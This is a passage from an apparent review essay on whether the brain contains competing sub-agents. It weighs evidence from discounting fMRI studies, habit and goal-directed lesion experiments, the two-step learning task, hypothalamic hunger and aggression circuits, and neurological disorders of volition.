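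McClure and his colleagues first looked for areas that were more active when one of the options was available that day. They found the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and receives many dopamine fibres, along with the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. They called these the β areas. They then looked for areas that were equally active whatever the delay. These included regions involved in seeing the screen and pressing the button, so they kept only those that were more active when the choice was difficult. They called these areas, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, the δ areas.

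They also compared the two sets of areas on trials that offered money that day. When people chose to wait, the δ areas were more active than the β areas, and when people took the same-day money, the two sets were about equally active. The researchers concluded that the two systems compete, and likened them to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people choosing between squirts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

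The main difficulty is that people value money more when they can have it now, so any area whose activity followed the overall value of the options would be more active on the "today" trials, whether or not it belonged to an impatient system. To control for this, McClure and his colleagues estimated the value of each choice, removed its effect statistically, and found that the effect in the β areas was still significant. But their estimate assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week. For someone who discounts hyperbolically, a constant rate understates how much value a payment loses in its first weeks. Some of that loss would have remained in the data and looked like a special response to immediacy.

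### The test that separates one system from two

A better test uses each person's own discount rate. An impatient person might value $40 in a month at $16 now, and a patient person might value it at $35. If a brain area's activity reflects the value that guides people's choices, its response to the offer should be weak in the first person and strong in the second. In an impatient system, the response should fall more steeply with delay than the person's choices imply, and in a patient system it should fall less steeply.

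In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher ran this test on ten people. As Glimcher and colleagues describe the design, every choice was between $20 immediately and a larger sum delayed by six hours to six months. Each person made 576 to 720 choices over several sessions, the last one or two in the scanner. For each paid session, the researchers paid out four randomly chosen decisions by debit card, at exactly the promised time. Because the immediate option never varied, any activity that varied with the offers had to reflect the delayed one.

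The most impulsive person's discount rate was more than ten times the most patient person's. In each of them, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and posterior cingulate cortex tracked the value of the delayed sum at that person's own discount rate. These are three of McClure's four β areas, and activity in a system that valued only immediate money should not have changed with the delayed sum. Glimcher and colleagues found that none of the three areas discounted faster or slower than the person did, or at a different rate from the others, and therefore found "no evidence of separable neural agents".

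In a second experiment, Kable and Glimcher (2010) added 60 days to every option. If an impatient system drives people towards immediate rewards, it should not respond when the soonest payment is two months away, and people should become more patient. But people were just as impatient as before, measured from the soonest payment on offer. Activity in the same brain areas still tracked value, though it was lower overall. The paper, *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, proposes that people discount relative to the soonest reward they can get, and that a few valuation areas form a final common pathway to choice.

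This result is a problem for nearly every account, because people who discount in this way don't reverse their preferences. Someone who takes €10 now over €12 in two weeks would also take €10 in ten weeks over €12 in twelve. The size of the immediacy effect evidently varies between experiments. Albrecht and colleagues report that in their earlier study, people took the sooner sum in 51% of choices that included money that day and in 41% of choices that didn't. The shift towards patience is real but modest, and anyone who attributes it to an impatient self also has to explain why people still chose the sooner sum so often when nothing was available for weeks.

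### Later evidence on both sides

The two accounts involve overlapping brain regions. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues, 2015) lists the regions in each account, and all three areas of the single system also belong to the β system. Finding these areas active during an impatient choice therefore does little to favour either account. A meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, found that choices of the smaller, sooner reward activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, and so did higher subjective value. Only the frontal pole was specific to impatient choices. No area was consistently more active when people chose to wait, which is weak evidence against a patient valuation system, although averaging across different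 experiments can hide a real effect.

The best later evidence for McClure's view comes from *Delay discounting without decision-making*, in which people saw rewards but didn't have to choose between them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum didn't differ between delays of 10 and 100 days, although it should have if there were a single valuation system. Immediacy may therefore matter in its own right. Another possible explanation in the paper is that people ignored the difference between the two delays because they had no decision to make.

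In Albrecht and colleagues' own experiment, thirty volunteers lay in the scanner while someone else chose between sooner and later payments for them. The ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and neighbouring β areas were again more active when the volunteers might get money that day, even though they couldn't influence the outcome. So this activity doesn't require the person being scanned to make a choice, impatient or otherwise, and could equally be a response to good news.

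Single-neuron recordings in animals fit one system better than two. Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz, among others, found that dopamine neurons respond less to a promised reward as the delay grows, in parallel with the animal's own discounting. Overall, the evidence favours a shared valuation system that may give some extra weight to immediate rewards, and gives little support to two systems with different discount rates.

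### Self-control acting on a shared value

If the brain has only one valuation system, we still need to explain how the dieter sometimes refuses the cake. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* contrasts the two-system view with the view that a single system represents both immediate and delayed outcomes, and cites studies of food choice in support of the single-system view. In these studies, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines how tasty a food is with how healthy it is.

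In the best-known of them, by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009), dieters rated foods separately for taste and healthiness, then chose in a scanner which ones they would rather eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of the food both in dieters who controlled themselves well and in those who didn't. In the successful dieters it reflected healthiness as well as taste, and in the others only taste. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active when people resisted a tasty but unhealthy food, and its activity was linked to the change in the value signal. On this account, a dieter refuses cake because giving more weight to its effect on her health lowers her single valuation of it, not because a patient system overrides an impatient one.

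Scans alone can't show that the lateral area causes the change, but stimulation studies can test this. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often. Choices between two delayed rewards didn't change. If the area were a patient self that valued future rewards, disrupting it should have made people less patient in those choices too. The result fits better with a control process that people need mainly when an immediate reward is available.

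Figner's study fits less neatly with the idea that control works by changing value. People rated the rewards as just as attractive after the disruption as before, so control may act between valuing an option and choosing it. But Mickael Camus and colleagues (2009) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced how much people would pay for snacks, which looks like a change in value. The two studies targeted different sides of the brain and addressed different questions, so their findings may be compatible. In both, the stimulation affected a process that influences choices. That process could belong to the executive control networks and needn't have goals of its own.

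### Whether there is a value signal at all

Both sides have assumed that the brain computes a value for each option and compares the values on a common scale. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this. They argue that a brain could learn which choice to make without computing how much each option is worth, and that activity which correlates with value may reflect something that usually accompanies value, such as attention.

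Their challenge is easier to take seriously because someone might choose between €10 and €12 without valuing either, by comparing money with money and time with time. She might be offered €10 now or €12 in two weeks, and then €10 in ten weeks or €12 in twelve. The later payment is 20% larger in both choices. Two weeks is very long compared with no wait, but twelve weeks is only 20% longer than ten. If she compares proportions, she might therefore take the €10 in the first choice and the €12 in the second. Her preference would reverse even though she had no separate impatient and patient selves and assigned no value to either option.

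In *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, Keidel, Schröder and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such comparisons. They scanned 31 students' brains and tracked their eye movements during choices such as €24 today or €35 in 29 days. Half the trials showed a calendar date instead of the number of days. The students were more patient when they saw dates, and their eyes moved more often between the two times or between the two amounts, as one would expect if they were comparing them directly. Brain areas associated with imagining future events were also more active. Keidel and colleagues think dates may make a delayed reward feel closer.

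These results make it likely that people sometimes compare attributes, but they don't show that the brain has no value signal. Someone can look back and forth between two dates and still end up with a value for each option. The match between brain activity and each person's own discount rate is also good evidence for something very like value, though Hayden and Niv are right that a correlation can't establish what the activity is for. Even if the brain turned out to have no value signal, as they suggest, the case for two selves would get no stronger, because two valuation systems would also need values.

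### Ainslie's bargaining between successive interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes that a person can contain competing parties without separate brain tissue for each. In his account, a person with a single valuation system that discounts hyperbolically wants different things at different times. On most days of the month, a dieter wants to lose weight, but she wants cake for the few minutes when it is in front of her. Ainslie calls these competing wants *interests*. Each is dominant at a different time, but while one is dominant, she can plan around the others. On the morning of a party, for example, she can ask her friend not to offer her any cake, which limits what she will be able to do that evening.

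She can also restrain herself without outside help by treating today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the offer of €10 now or €12 in two weeks will return every ten weeks, and she values it by the hyperbolic rule above. Taken alone, the immediate €10 is better by €1.43. But she may think that if she gives in today, she will give in every time. She then has to compare always taking the €10 with always waiting. Valued from today, waiting is better by €0.20 on the next occasion, €0.22 on the one after that, and gradually less from then on. Over ten future occasions these gains total €1.44, just enough to make always waiting the better policy.

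Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by cheating but do better over time if both cooperate. On each occasion, the dieter would most like to eat the cake today and start refusing it tomorrow. If she does so every time, she never loses weight. She holds back because she expects a lapse today to make later lapses more likely. This also explains why she looks for exceptions. If cake on a birthday doesn't count as a precedent, she can eat it and keep her rule.

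Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009) tested a prediction of Ainslie's theory in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*. If people choose partly by precedent, they should favour immediate rewards less when choosing than when responding to the same rewards with nothing to decide. The researchers matched immediate and delayed rewards that each person had valued equally when choosing. With no choice to make, the immediate rewards were still the stronger incentive, both in behaviour and in brain activity. This result fits Ainslie's theory, but it would also be expected if a control process adds patience at the moment of choice.

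### The two selves against the five criteria

| Criterion | Impatient system (β areas) | Patient system (δ areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goal | Probably not. The areas also follow the value of delayed rewards, at the person's own discount rate | Not shown. The areas are active in every choice, and nobody has found a separate, more patient discount rate in them |
| Its own information | No evidence. They respond to the same amounts and dates as the rest of the brain | No evidence |
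| Flexibility when consequences change | Untested for the system by itself | Untested for the system by itself |
| Persistence over time | Discount rates are fairly stable, but they belong to the person | The same |
| Separability by damage or stimulation | Not shown | Partly. Disrupting the left lateral prefrontal cortex makes some choices less patient |

The last entry is the strongest, and it supports a separable control process more than a second self. Persistence is weaker evidence, because we would also expect a single valuer with a stable character to have a stable discount rate. Kable and Glimcher's subjects had similar discount rates from one session to the next, and Calluso and colleagues found that patterns of resting brain connectivity correlated with discount rates measured an average of 11 months later.

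The experiments weren't designed to test flexibility. In each of them, the amounts and dates changed for the whole person, who then chose differently.

Ainslie's interests do better on some of the criteria. Each has a goal, the same interests return for years, and the dieter's search for a birthday exception is flexible. But her interest in cake has no information or skills of its own. When it is dominant, it uses all of her memory and ingenuity, and an hour later her interest in losing weight uses the same ones. An interest is much closer to the whole dieter at one moment than to a component of her. So it isn't a sub-agent in the sense used here, even if "part of me wants the cake" is a natural way for her to describe it.

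## Habits, plans and drives as candidate sub-agents

The dieter may eat cake for reasons that have little to do with impatience. If she has stopped at the same bakery every evening for years, she may walk in out of habit even the day after its cake made her ill. Or she may just be very hungry. Neuroscientists study habit and hunger mostly in rats and mice, because in these animals they can destroy or switch on small groups of cells. Their experiments offer candidate sub-agents that are much better defined than the impatient and patient valuation systems.

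A *controller* is any process that can select actions, whether or not it counts as an agent. Habit and planning are controllers. A *drive*, such as hunger, is a bodily need that changes what an animal seeks.

### The devaluation test

A rat may press a lever because it expects to get food and wants it, which psychologists call a *goal-directed* action. It may also press out of *habit*, meaning that past rewards have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so the lever now triggers the press whether or not the rat wants food.

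Pressing a lever out of habit and pressing it to get food look the same until the food loses its value. *Investigating habits* describes an early *devaluation* experiment in which animals learned to press a lever for food, then ate the food along with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they had an aversion to the food. The experimenter then returned them to the lever but delivered no food. An animal that presses because it expects the food should press less straight away, while one with a habit should press as before. The test has to leave out the food because an animal that got something nauseating when it pressed could learn to stop, and its pressing would no longer show what had controlled it at the start.

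Animals with moderate training press less. After much more training, they often keep pressing for food that they no longer want.

The devaluation test is very close to the criterion of flexibility when consequences change. Experimenters identify habits by their failure to adjust, so a habit is almost by definition a poor candidate for a sub-agent. Goal-directed control does adjust, but it may simply be the whole animal acting for a reason.

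### Lesions that separate the two controllers

One experiment on 32 rats found both controllers in the same animals. The researchers destroyed the prelimbic cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex, just below it, in another 11. The other ten had surgery that left the brain intact. Every rat then learned to press levers in two chambers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. Each rat earned about 500 rewards in one chamber and 50 in the other. Before the test, the researchers let each rat eat as much as it wanted of one food for an hour, which made that food less attractive but not the other. They excluded five rats whose lesions were one-sided or had spread.

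| Rats | Lever that had paid 50 times | Lever that had paid about 500 times |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10) | Goal-directed | Habit |
| Prelimbic damage (10) | Habit | Habit |
| Infralimbic damage (7) | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

Rats with infralimbic damage still adjusted their behavior to the value of the food after 500 rewards. This suggests that long training normally leaves goal-directed control in place and adds a habit that overrides it. However, the groups were small, and the statistical interaction behind this conclusion only just reached significance.

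Damage to the striatum can also separate habits from goal-directed actions. The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures beneath the cortex. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press for sugar on a schedule that normally produces habits, and then gave them an aversion to sugar. Intact rats and rats with damage to the inner part of the upper striatum kept pressing, but rats with damage to its outer part pressed less. Damage to the inner part stops animals from adjusting goal-directed actions when a reward changes value, according to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*.

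Intact animals can switch between the controllers as their surroundings change. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, mice pressed a lever for food in two settings. Intact mice were goal-directed in the setting where food depended on how many times they pressed, and habitual in the one where it depended on how much time had passed. Mice with damage to the premotor cortex were habitual in both.

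These are double dissociations, so habits and goal-directed actions are separable in rodents, but the damaged areas need not be the controllers. Ostlund and Balleine (2005), in *Lesions of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Disrupt the Acquisition But Not the Expression*, found that medial prefrontal damage interferes with learning goal-directed actions but not with performing ones already learned. The prelimbic cortex may therefore help a rat learn what a lever press leads to, while other areas use that knowledge later.

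The evidence in people is weaker. Sanne de Wit and her colleagues (2018) tried five times to turn people's goal-directed responses into habits through extra training, and failed each time. People obviously have habits, but it may take much more than a few laboratory sessions to create one that persists after the reward is devalued.

### Learning with and without a model

Computational neuroscientists make the distinction more precise by asking what a learner stores. A *model-free* learner stores a single value, $Q$, for each action. After each reward $r$, it corrects the value by a fraction $\alpha$ of the *prediction error*, which is the difference between the reward it got and the one it expected:

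$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises an action's value from 0.5 to 0.6. The stored number contains no information about what the reward was. If the reward was food and the food becomes disgusting, the value stays high until the learner has tried the action again and received a lower reward. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose, so the value of pressing the lever falls as soon as the food becomes disgusting.

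Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the *two-step task* to measure both kinds of learning in people. Seventeen volunteers each made 201 choices between two Tibetan characters that meant nothing to them. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. On the coloured screen, the volunteers chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so the volunteers had reason to keep learning.

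The two kinds of learner differ most when an unusual transition ends in a reward. Suppose that character A usually leads to green and B to blue, but this time A leads to blue and the person wins money there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A because that choice was rewarded, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B usually leads to blue.

Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two, in which $w$ is the weight of the model-based value:

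$$Q(A)=w\,(0.7\,V_{\text{green}}+0.3\,V_{\text{blue}})+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(A)$$

If every value starts at 0.5 and the win raises both the value of blue and the model-free value of A to 0.6, the next choice looks like this:

| Learner | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model-based | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mixture, 39% model-based | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The 39% is the median weight that Daw and colleagues estimated from their volunteers' choices. With these numbers, a person would favour B only if the weight were above about 71%. The volunteers varied a lot. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of simple reinforcement, and ten showed the effect of planning.

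A weighted sum is weak evidence for two systems, for the reason Diederich gave about the economists' two selves. Daw and colleagues therefore also scanned their volunteers. On the standard theory, dopamine carries a purely model-free prediction error to the ventral striatum. They found that activity there reflected both kinds of prediction, and was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. They concluded that this challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner.

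Other experiments also suggest that the two kinds of learning share information. *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex* reviews monkey recordings in which the activity of neurons in the striatum predicted whether a reward would be large or small on the first trial after the rewards had changed. The monkeys had to work out the reward's size from their knowledge of which stimulus followed which. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* (Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan, 2012) found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices more model-based, which is surprising if dopamine mainly trains a model-free system.

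*Predictive representations* proposes that a single learning rule can explain the results of the striatal lesions. The outer striatum would learn a value for each action directly. The inner striatum would apply the same rule to a stored summary of which situations tend to follow each action, so it would adjust when one of those situations changed in value. If this is right, the lesions separate two kinds of stored information, which don't need separate decision processes.

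### Whether the two-step task misclassifies people

The claim that people mix the two kinds of learning assumes they understand the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many don't. Suppose someone chooses A, an unusual transition takes her to blue, and she wins there. If she thinks the transition means the two characters have swapped destinations, she will choose A again to get back to blue. She is planning with the wrong model, but the standard analysis counts her choice as evidence of model-free learning.

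To test this, Feher da Silva and Hare replaced the abstract instructions with stories about magic carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the unusual transitions (*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, 2018). Twenty-one people did the carpet version and 24 did the spaceship version. In the 2020 paper, they report that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

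The opposite error is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that after fairly small changes to the task's design, a purely model-free learner produces the pattern researchers usually take as evidence of planning. The brain evidence is also disputed. A later reanalysis found flaws in earlier reports of mixed prediction errors in the ventral striatum, and its corrected analysis found no model-free errors there.

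Knowing the structure of a task doesn't guarantee planning either. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found that how people moved a computer mouse could reveal knowledge of the task that they didn't use in their choices. People may also adjust how much they plan. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, conclude that the environment's demands guide the balance between the two strategies.

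This weakens the claim that a model-free learner constantly competes with a planner inside every person. A single learner that has an inaccurate model, and plans more when planning is worthwhile, would explain much of the human data. None of this casts doubt on habits in rats, because the evidence from rat lesions doesn't depend on the two-step task.

### Redish's decision systems

In *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (2015), Regier and the neuroscientist David Redish divide the controllers more finely, into four systems, each with its own anatomy and its own way of selecting actions.

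| System | How it selects an action | Main anatomy | The dieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Inherited wiring links a stimulus to a response | Spinal cord and brainstem | She pulls her hand back from a hot cake tin |
| Pavlovian | The animal learns when to release a behaviour typical of its species | Amygdala and periaqueductal gray | She moves towards the smell of baking |
| Procedural | A cue releases a stored chain of actions | Motor cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia | She turns in at the bakery on her way home |
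| Deliberative | The animal imagines outcomes and compares them | Hippocampus and prefrontal cortex | She pictures her sister's wedding and walks past |

This differs from the contrast between an impulsive self and a rational one, because a fast system needn't be impulsive. An experienced fire chief can make the right decision without deliberating.

Regier and Redish's main evidence is that animals value the same thing differently depending on how researchers test them. In one study, rats worked harder for a drug than for saccharin when only one of them was available, but chose saccharin when they could have either. Regier and Redish think this explains why small payments help people stop using drugs. Patients in one programme earned $2.50 for their first clean urine sample and about $16 for one at the end of the first month. Based on what cocaine users say they would buy at different prices,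 these payments should have reduced use by about 1.6% and 17%, respectively. In 21 of 27 trials, payments had a larger effect than this kind of calculation predicted. Across all 27, the median prediction was less than half the actual effect. Regier and Redish suggest that a concrete alternative to the drug prompts patients to deliberate.

Other explanations are possible. Patients who enter treatment already have reasons to stop that the price calculation leaves out, as Regier and Redish acknowledge, and the programmes differed in what other treatment they included. A single valuer whose preferences depended on the options in front of it could also behave like the rats. The four systems are a useful way to distinguish different computations, but only deliberation looks much like an agent, and it draws on nearly everything the animal knows.

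### Selecting actions without a judge

If several controllers share one body, something has to select which of them moves it. A selector that understood and compared the actions they would produce would be a homunculus. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed in 1999 that the basal ganglia make this selection with a much simpler mechanism.

The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the circuits that produce movements, so each possible action has a brake on it. Many areas of the cortex send the striatum signals that favor particular actions. A signal for one action activates striatal cells in the *direct pathway*, which inhibit the output cells for that action and release its brake. Meanwhile, the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, excites the output cells broadly and strengthens the brakes on all actions.

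In a toy version with two actions, the brake on each action equals half the sum of the two requests' strengths, minus the strength of the request for that action. If the request to eat cake has a strength of 0.8 and the request to leave the kitchen has a strength of 0.5, the brake on eating is 0.65 − 0.8 = −0.15, so eating goes ahead. The brake on leaving is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, so the dieter stays. The circuit selects the stronger request without representing what the actions are or the reasons for them.

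The same circuit will select a bad action if the signal for it is strong enough. In a simulation from *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior*, the prefrontal part of the model quickly learned that an action had lost its value, but the habit part kept producing it. This shows that a brain with no part that judges between actions could act out of habit despite having better information, though a simulation can't show that real brains work this way.

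The competing systems also influence one another. An animal works harder for a food when it hears a sound that has regularly come before that food. *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* describes this effect as an interaction between two forms of learning.

Many areas of the cortex have their own loops through the basal ganglia, so the same mechanism could select among thoughts as well as movements. In *Agents of the mind*, Houk (2005) starts from the loops through the basal ganglia and cerebellum that generate voluntary movements. He proposes that the mind is a network of similar units, which he calls agents, each made of a cortical area and its loops. Like the agents of Minsky, whom he cites, each does a limited job. A loop that helps to aim the hand can be an agent in this sense without wanting anything, so further evidence would be needed to show that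 any of these units is a sub-agent.

### Hunger and aggression in the hypothalamus

Drives have the most precisely identified circuits. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, contains a small group of *AGRP neurons*, named after a protein they release. These neurons become more active when an animal is short of energy. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson genetically modified them in mice to respond to light. When the light was switched on, well-fed mice started eating voraciously within minutes, without any training. The more neurons responded, the more the mice ate. In 2005 Serge Luquet and his colleagues killed the same neurons in adult mice, which then stopped eating enough to survive. Newborn mice that lost the neurons grew up eating almost normally, so a developing brain can evidently compensate.

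Hunger also suppresses other needs. Christian Burnett and his colleagues (2016) tested mice whose hunger conflicted with thirst, fear, anxiety or social contact, and found that hunger often took priority, in many cases only when food was within reach. Amber Alhadeff and her colleagues (2018) found that hungry mice responded less to the lasting pain of inflammation but still reacted to sudden pain, which warns of immediate danger. Activating the connections from AGRP neurons to a region of the brainstem had a similar effect. A drive can therefore take priority by weakening the signals behind a competing drive, without the brain comparing the two.

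Aggression may be the best case of a drive that persists over time. In 2011 Dayu Lin and her colleagues stimulated cells in another part of the hypothalamus in male mice, and the mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. Aditya Nair and his colleagues (2023) recorded from many cells in this area during fights and found that their combined activity behaved approximately like a *line attractor*. A marble in a long, level gutter behaves similarly. It stays where it is left when pushed along the gutter, but rolls back when pushed up the side. Activity in the mice moved along the line as an encounter escalated and then returned only slowly.

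The persistence depends on how fast activity decays. If $x$ is the position along the line, then with no further input

$$x(t)=x(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the decay time. With a decay time of 100 seconds, 74% of the activity remains after 30 seconds. With a decay time of one second, almost none does.

A pattern like this could just reflect a long series of provocations. To test this, Amit Vinograd and his colleagues (2024) held male mice still as the animals watched other mice fight, and stimulated selected cells with light. When they stimulated cells that contributed to the line, each pulse moved the activity further along it and the change lasted. When they pushed activity off the line, it quickly returned. This is good evidence that the circuit itself maintains the state. But a position on the line reflects how intense the aggressive state is, not whom to attack or why.

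These results come from mice. People also have AGRP neurons, and mutations in a receptor these neurons act through can cause severe overeating, so the human hunger circuit is probably similar. Nobody has switched on only these neurons in a person or recorded a line attractor for human anger.

### Whether hunger has its own information

AGRP neurons respond to hormones in the blood that reflect how much energy the body has, so in that sense the hunger circuit has some information of its own. But to get a cake, the dieter also needs to know where the bakery is, whether it is open and which cakes she likes. To count as a sub-agent, the circuit would have to do more than prompt her to use that knowledge as she ordinarily does.

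In 2015, Yiming Chen and colleagues found that AGRP activity in hungry mice drops within seconds of food appearing, before the mouse eats. Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that year that cues related to food also reduce it. The circuit therefore receives information about what food looks like and what predicts it, and the mouse must have learned at least some of this elsewhere in the brain.

Information also flows the other way. Livneh and colleagues (2017) recorded from the insular cortex of mice that had learned which pictures meant food. When the mice were hungry, neurons there responded more strongly to those pictures than to others, but not when the mice were full. Activating AGRP neurons in full mice restored the stronger response. The mice hadn't forgotten what the pictures meant, so hunger seems to have changed how much a memory stored elsewhere mattered.

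Hunger alone doesn't determine how much a rat values a particular food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry and the lever no longer delivered food. The rats pressed just as much as before, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. Likewise, rats that learn to press while full don't press more when made hungry, unless they have already eaten the food while hungry. Aponte's mice needed no training because the food was in front of them and eating is innate. To work for food that isn't there, an animal apparently has to remember what eating it was like when it was as hungry or as full as it is now.

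An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by the researcher Steve Byrnes that fits this division of labour. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has some crude senses, such as a visual area that detects movement and threats, but it can't form a concept like "bakery". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from the concepts active in the learning subsystem. The smell of a bakery could then affect hunger even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents bakeries. The essay says the theory is far from validated in its details, and the mouse results also fit simpler accounts.

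### The candidates against the five criteria

| Criterion | Habit | Goal-directed control | Hunger circuit | Aggression circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own goal | No. The action no longer depends on wanting the result | No. It serves whatever the animal currently wants | Yes, in a simple sense. It promotes eating until the need falls | Partly. It promotes attack, but on almost any target |
| Its own information | Very little. It stores links between cues and movements | No. It uses the animal's shared perception and memory | Partly. It tracks energy needs and gets the rest from elsewhere | Partly. It tracks how far an encounter has escalated |
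| Flexibility when consequences change | No. It adjusts only after repeated failure | Yes, but this may belong to the whole animal | Not shown for the circuit itself | Not shown for the circuit itself |
| Persistence over time | Yes | The ability persists, but its goals change | Yes. The need returns throughout life | Yes. The state outlasts the provocation |
| Separability by damage or stimulation | Yes, in rats | Yes, in rats and mice | Yes, in mice | Yes, in male mice |

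The hunger circuit comes closest to being a sub-agent, but flexibility is the criterion it least clearly meets. A hungry mouse whose usual path to food is blocked will find another, but it does so with the same spatial memory it uses to find water or a mate. An engineer could build a simulated learner with a separate memory and planner for each drive, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a mouse's hunger has either.

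Researchers could test this more directly by making one food poisonous and recording from AGRP neurons when it next appears. The mouse would probably avoid that food while staying hungry. Even if the neurons stopped responding to it, they might only be reflecting learning in the cortex or amygdala. To show that the circuit had adjusted by itself, the researchers would have to cut it off from those areas, which might also remove the input it needs to distinguish one food from another.

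## Whether the brain has a central decision-maker

Hunger and habit may be too simple to count as agents, but the brain could contain one part that makes the whole person an agent by starting her actions and settling her conflicts. Without it, the dieter would still have her hunger, her habits and her memories of cake, but she would not act on them. Some neurological patients come close to this condition.

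### Lost initiative, alien hands and artificial urges

People with akinetic mutism are awake and not paralysed, but they hardly move or speak, apparently because they have lost the motivation. Doctors call a milder form abulia. A stroke in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can cause either.

In alien limb syndrome, a limb, usually an arm, makes movements that look at least partly purposeful but that the patient says he didn't intend. *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome* describes hands that grasp things by themselves, or that join in or interfere when the other hand is doing a task. Some patients are surprised or frustrated by the movements, some don't notice them, and some deny that the limb is theirs.

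Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce something like a will to move. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and his colleagues reported on 13 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes over the inner surface of the frontal lobe. As *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* recounts, a weak current in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, gave patients an urge to move a specific part of the body. A stronger current at the same point made the muscles contract.

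Michel Desmurget and his colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the inferior parietal cortex made patients want to move. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts this desire with the uncontrollable urge produced by stimulating the supplementary motor area. When the surgeons increased the current to the parietal cortex, patients claimed to have made movements that they hadn't made, according to *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors*. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they denied having moved.

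Josef Parvizi and his colleagues (2013) stimulated the middle part of the cingulate cortex in two patients with epilepsy. Both patients felt that a challenge was coming and felt determined to get through it. One compared the feeling to driving into a storm.

These patients could support a good case for an agent module. Damage to one area stops people from starting actions on their own, even though they aren't paralyzed, and electrical current applied nearby produces urges or feelings of determination. In alien limb syndrome, the arm still makes purposeful movements, but the patient no longer feels that they are willing them, as if the module had lost its connection to the arm.

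The stimulation studies are small, however, and the reports are hard to interpret. *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether patients could distinguish an intention produced by the electrode from one of their own. If they could, the current may have produced something that only resembled an intention.

### Mapping the two disorders

*Lesion network localization of free will* (Darby, Joutsa and colleagues, 2018) is the most ambitious attempt to find the tissue behind these disorders. It divides the experience of free will into *volition*, the desire to act, and *agency*, the sense of being responsible for an action. Agency in this sense is a feeling, so a person could lose it and still be an agent.

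Darby and colleagues collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism or abulia and 50 of alien limb syndrome, all caused by strokes. The strokes had damaged very different places. Only 21% of the patients who had lost volition had damage in the anterior cingulate cortex. Others had it in the globus pallidus (29%), thalamus (25%), caudate (18%) or brainstem (11%), all far beneath the cortex. In the alien limb cases, the damage was scattered across the parietal lobes, the inner frontal cortex, the thalamus and the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres.

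They therefore used lesion network mapping, with a wiring map based on scans of 1,000 healthy people. All 28 lesions that impaired volition were in places whose activity rises and falls with that of the anterior cingulate cortex. Of the 50 lesions that caused alien limb syndrome, 45 were linked in the same way to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

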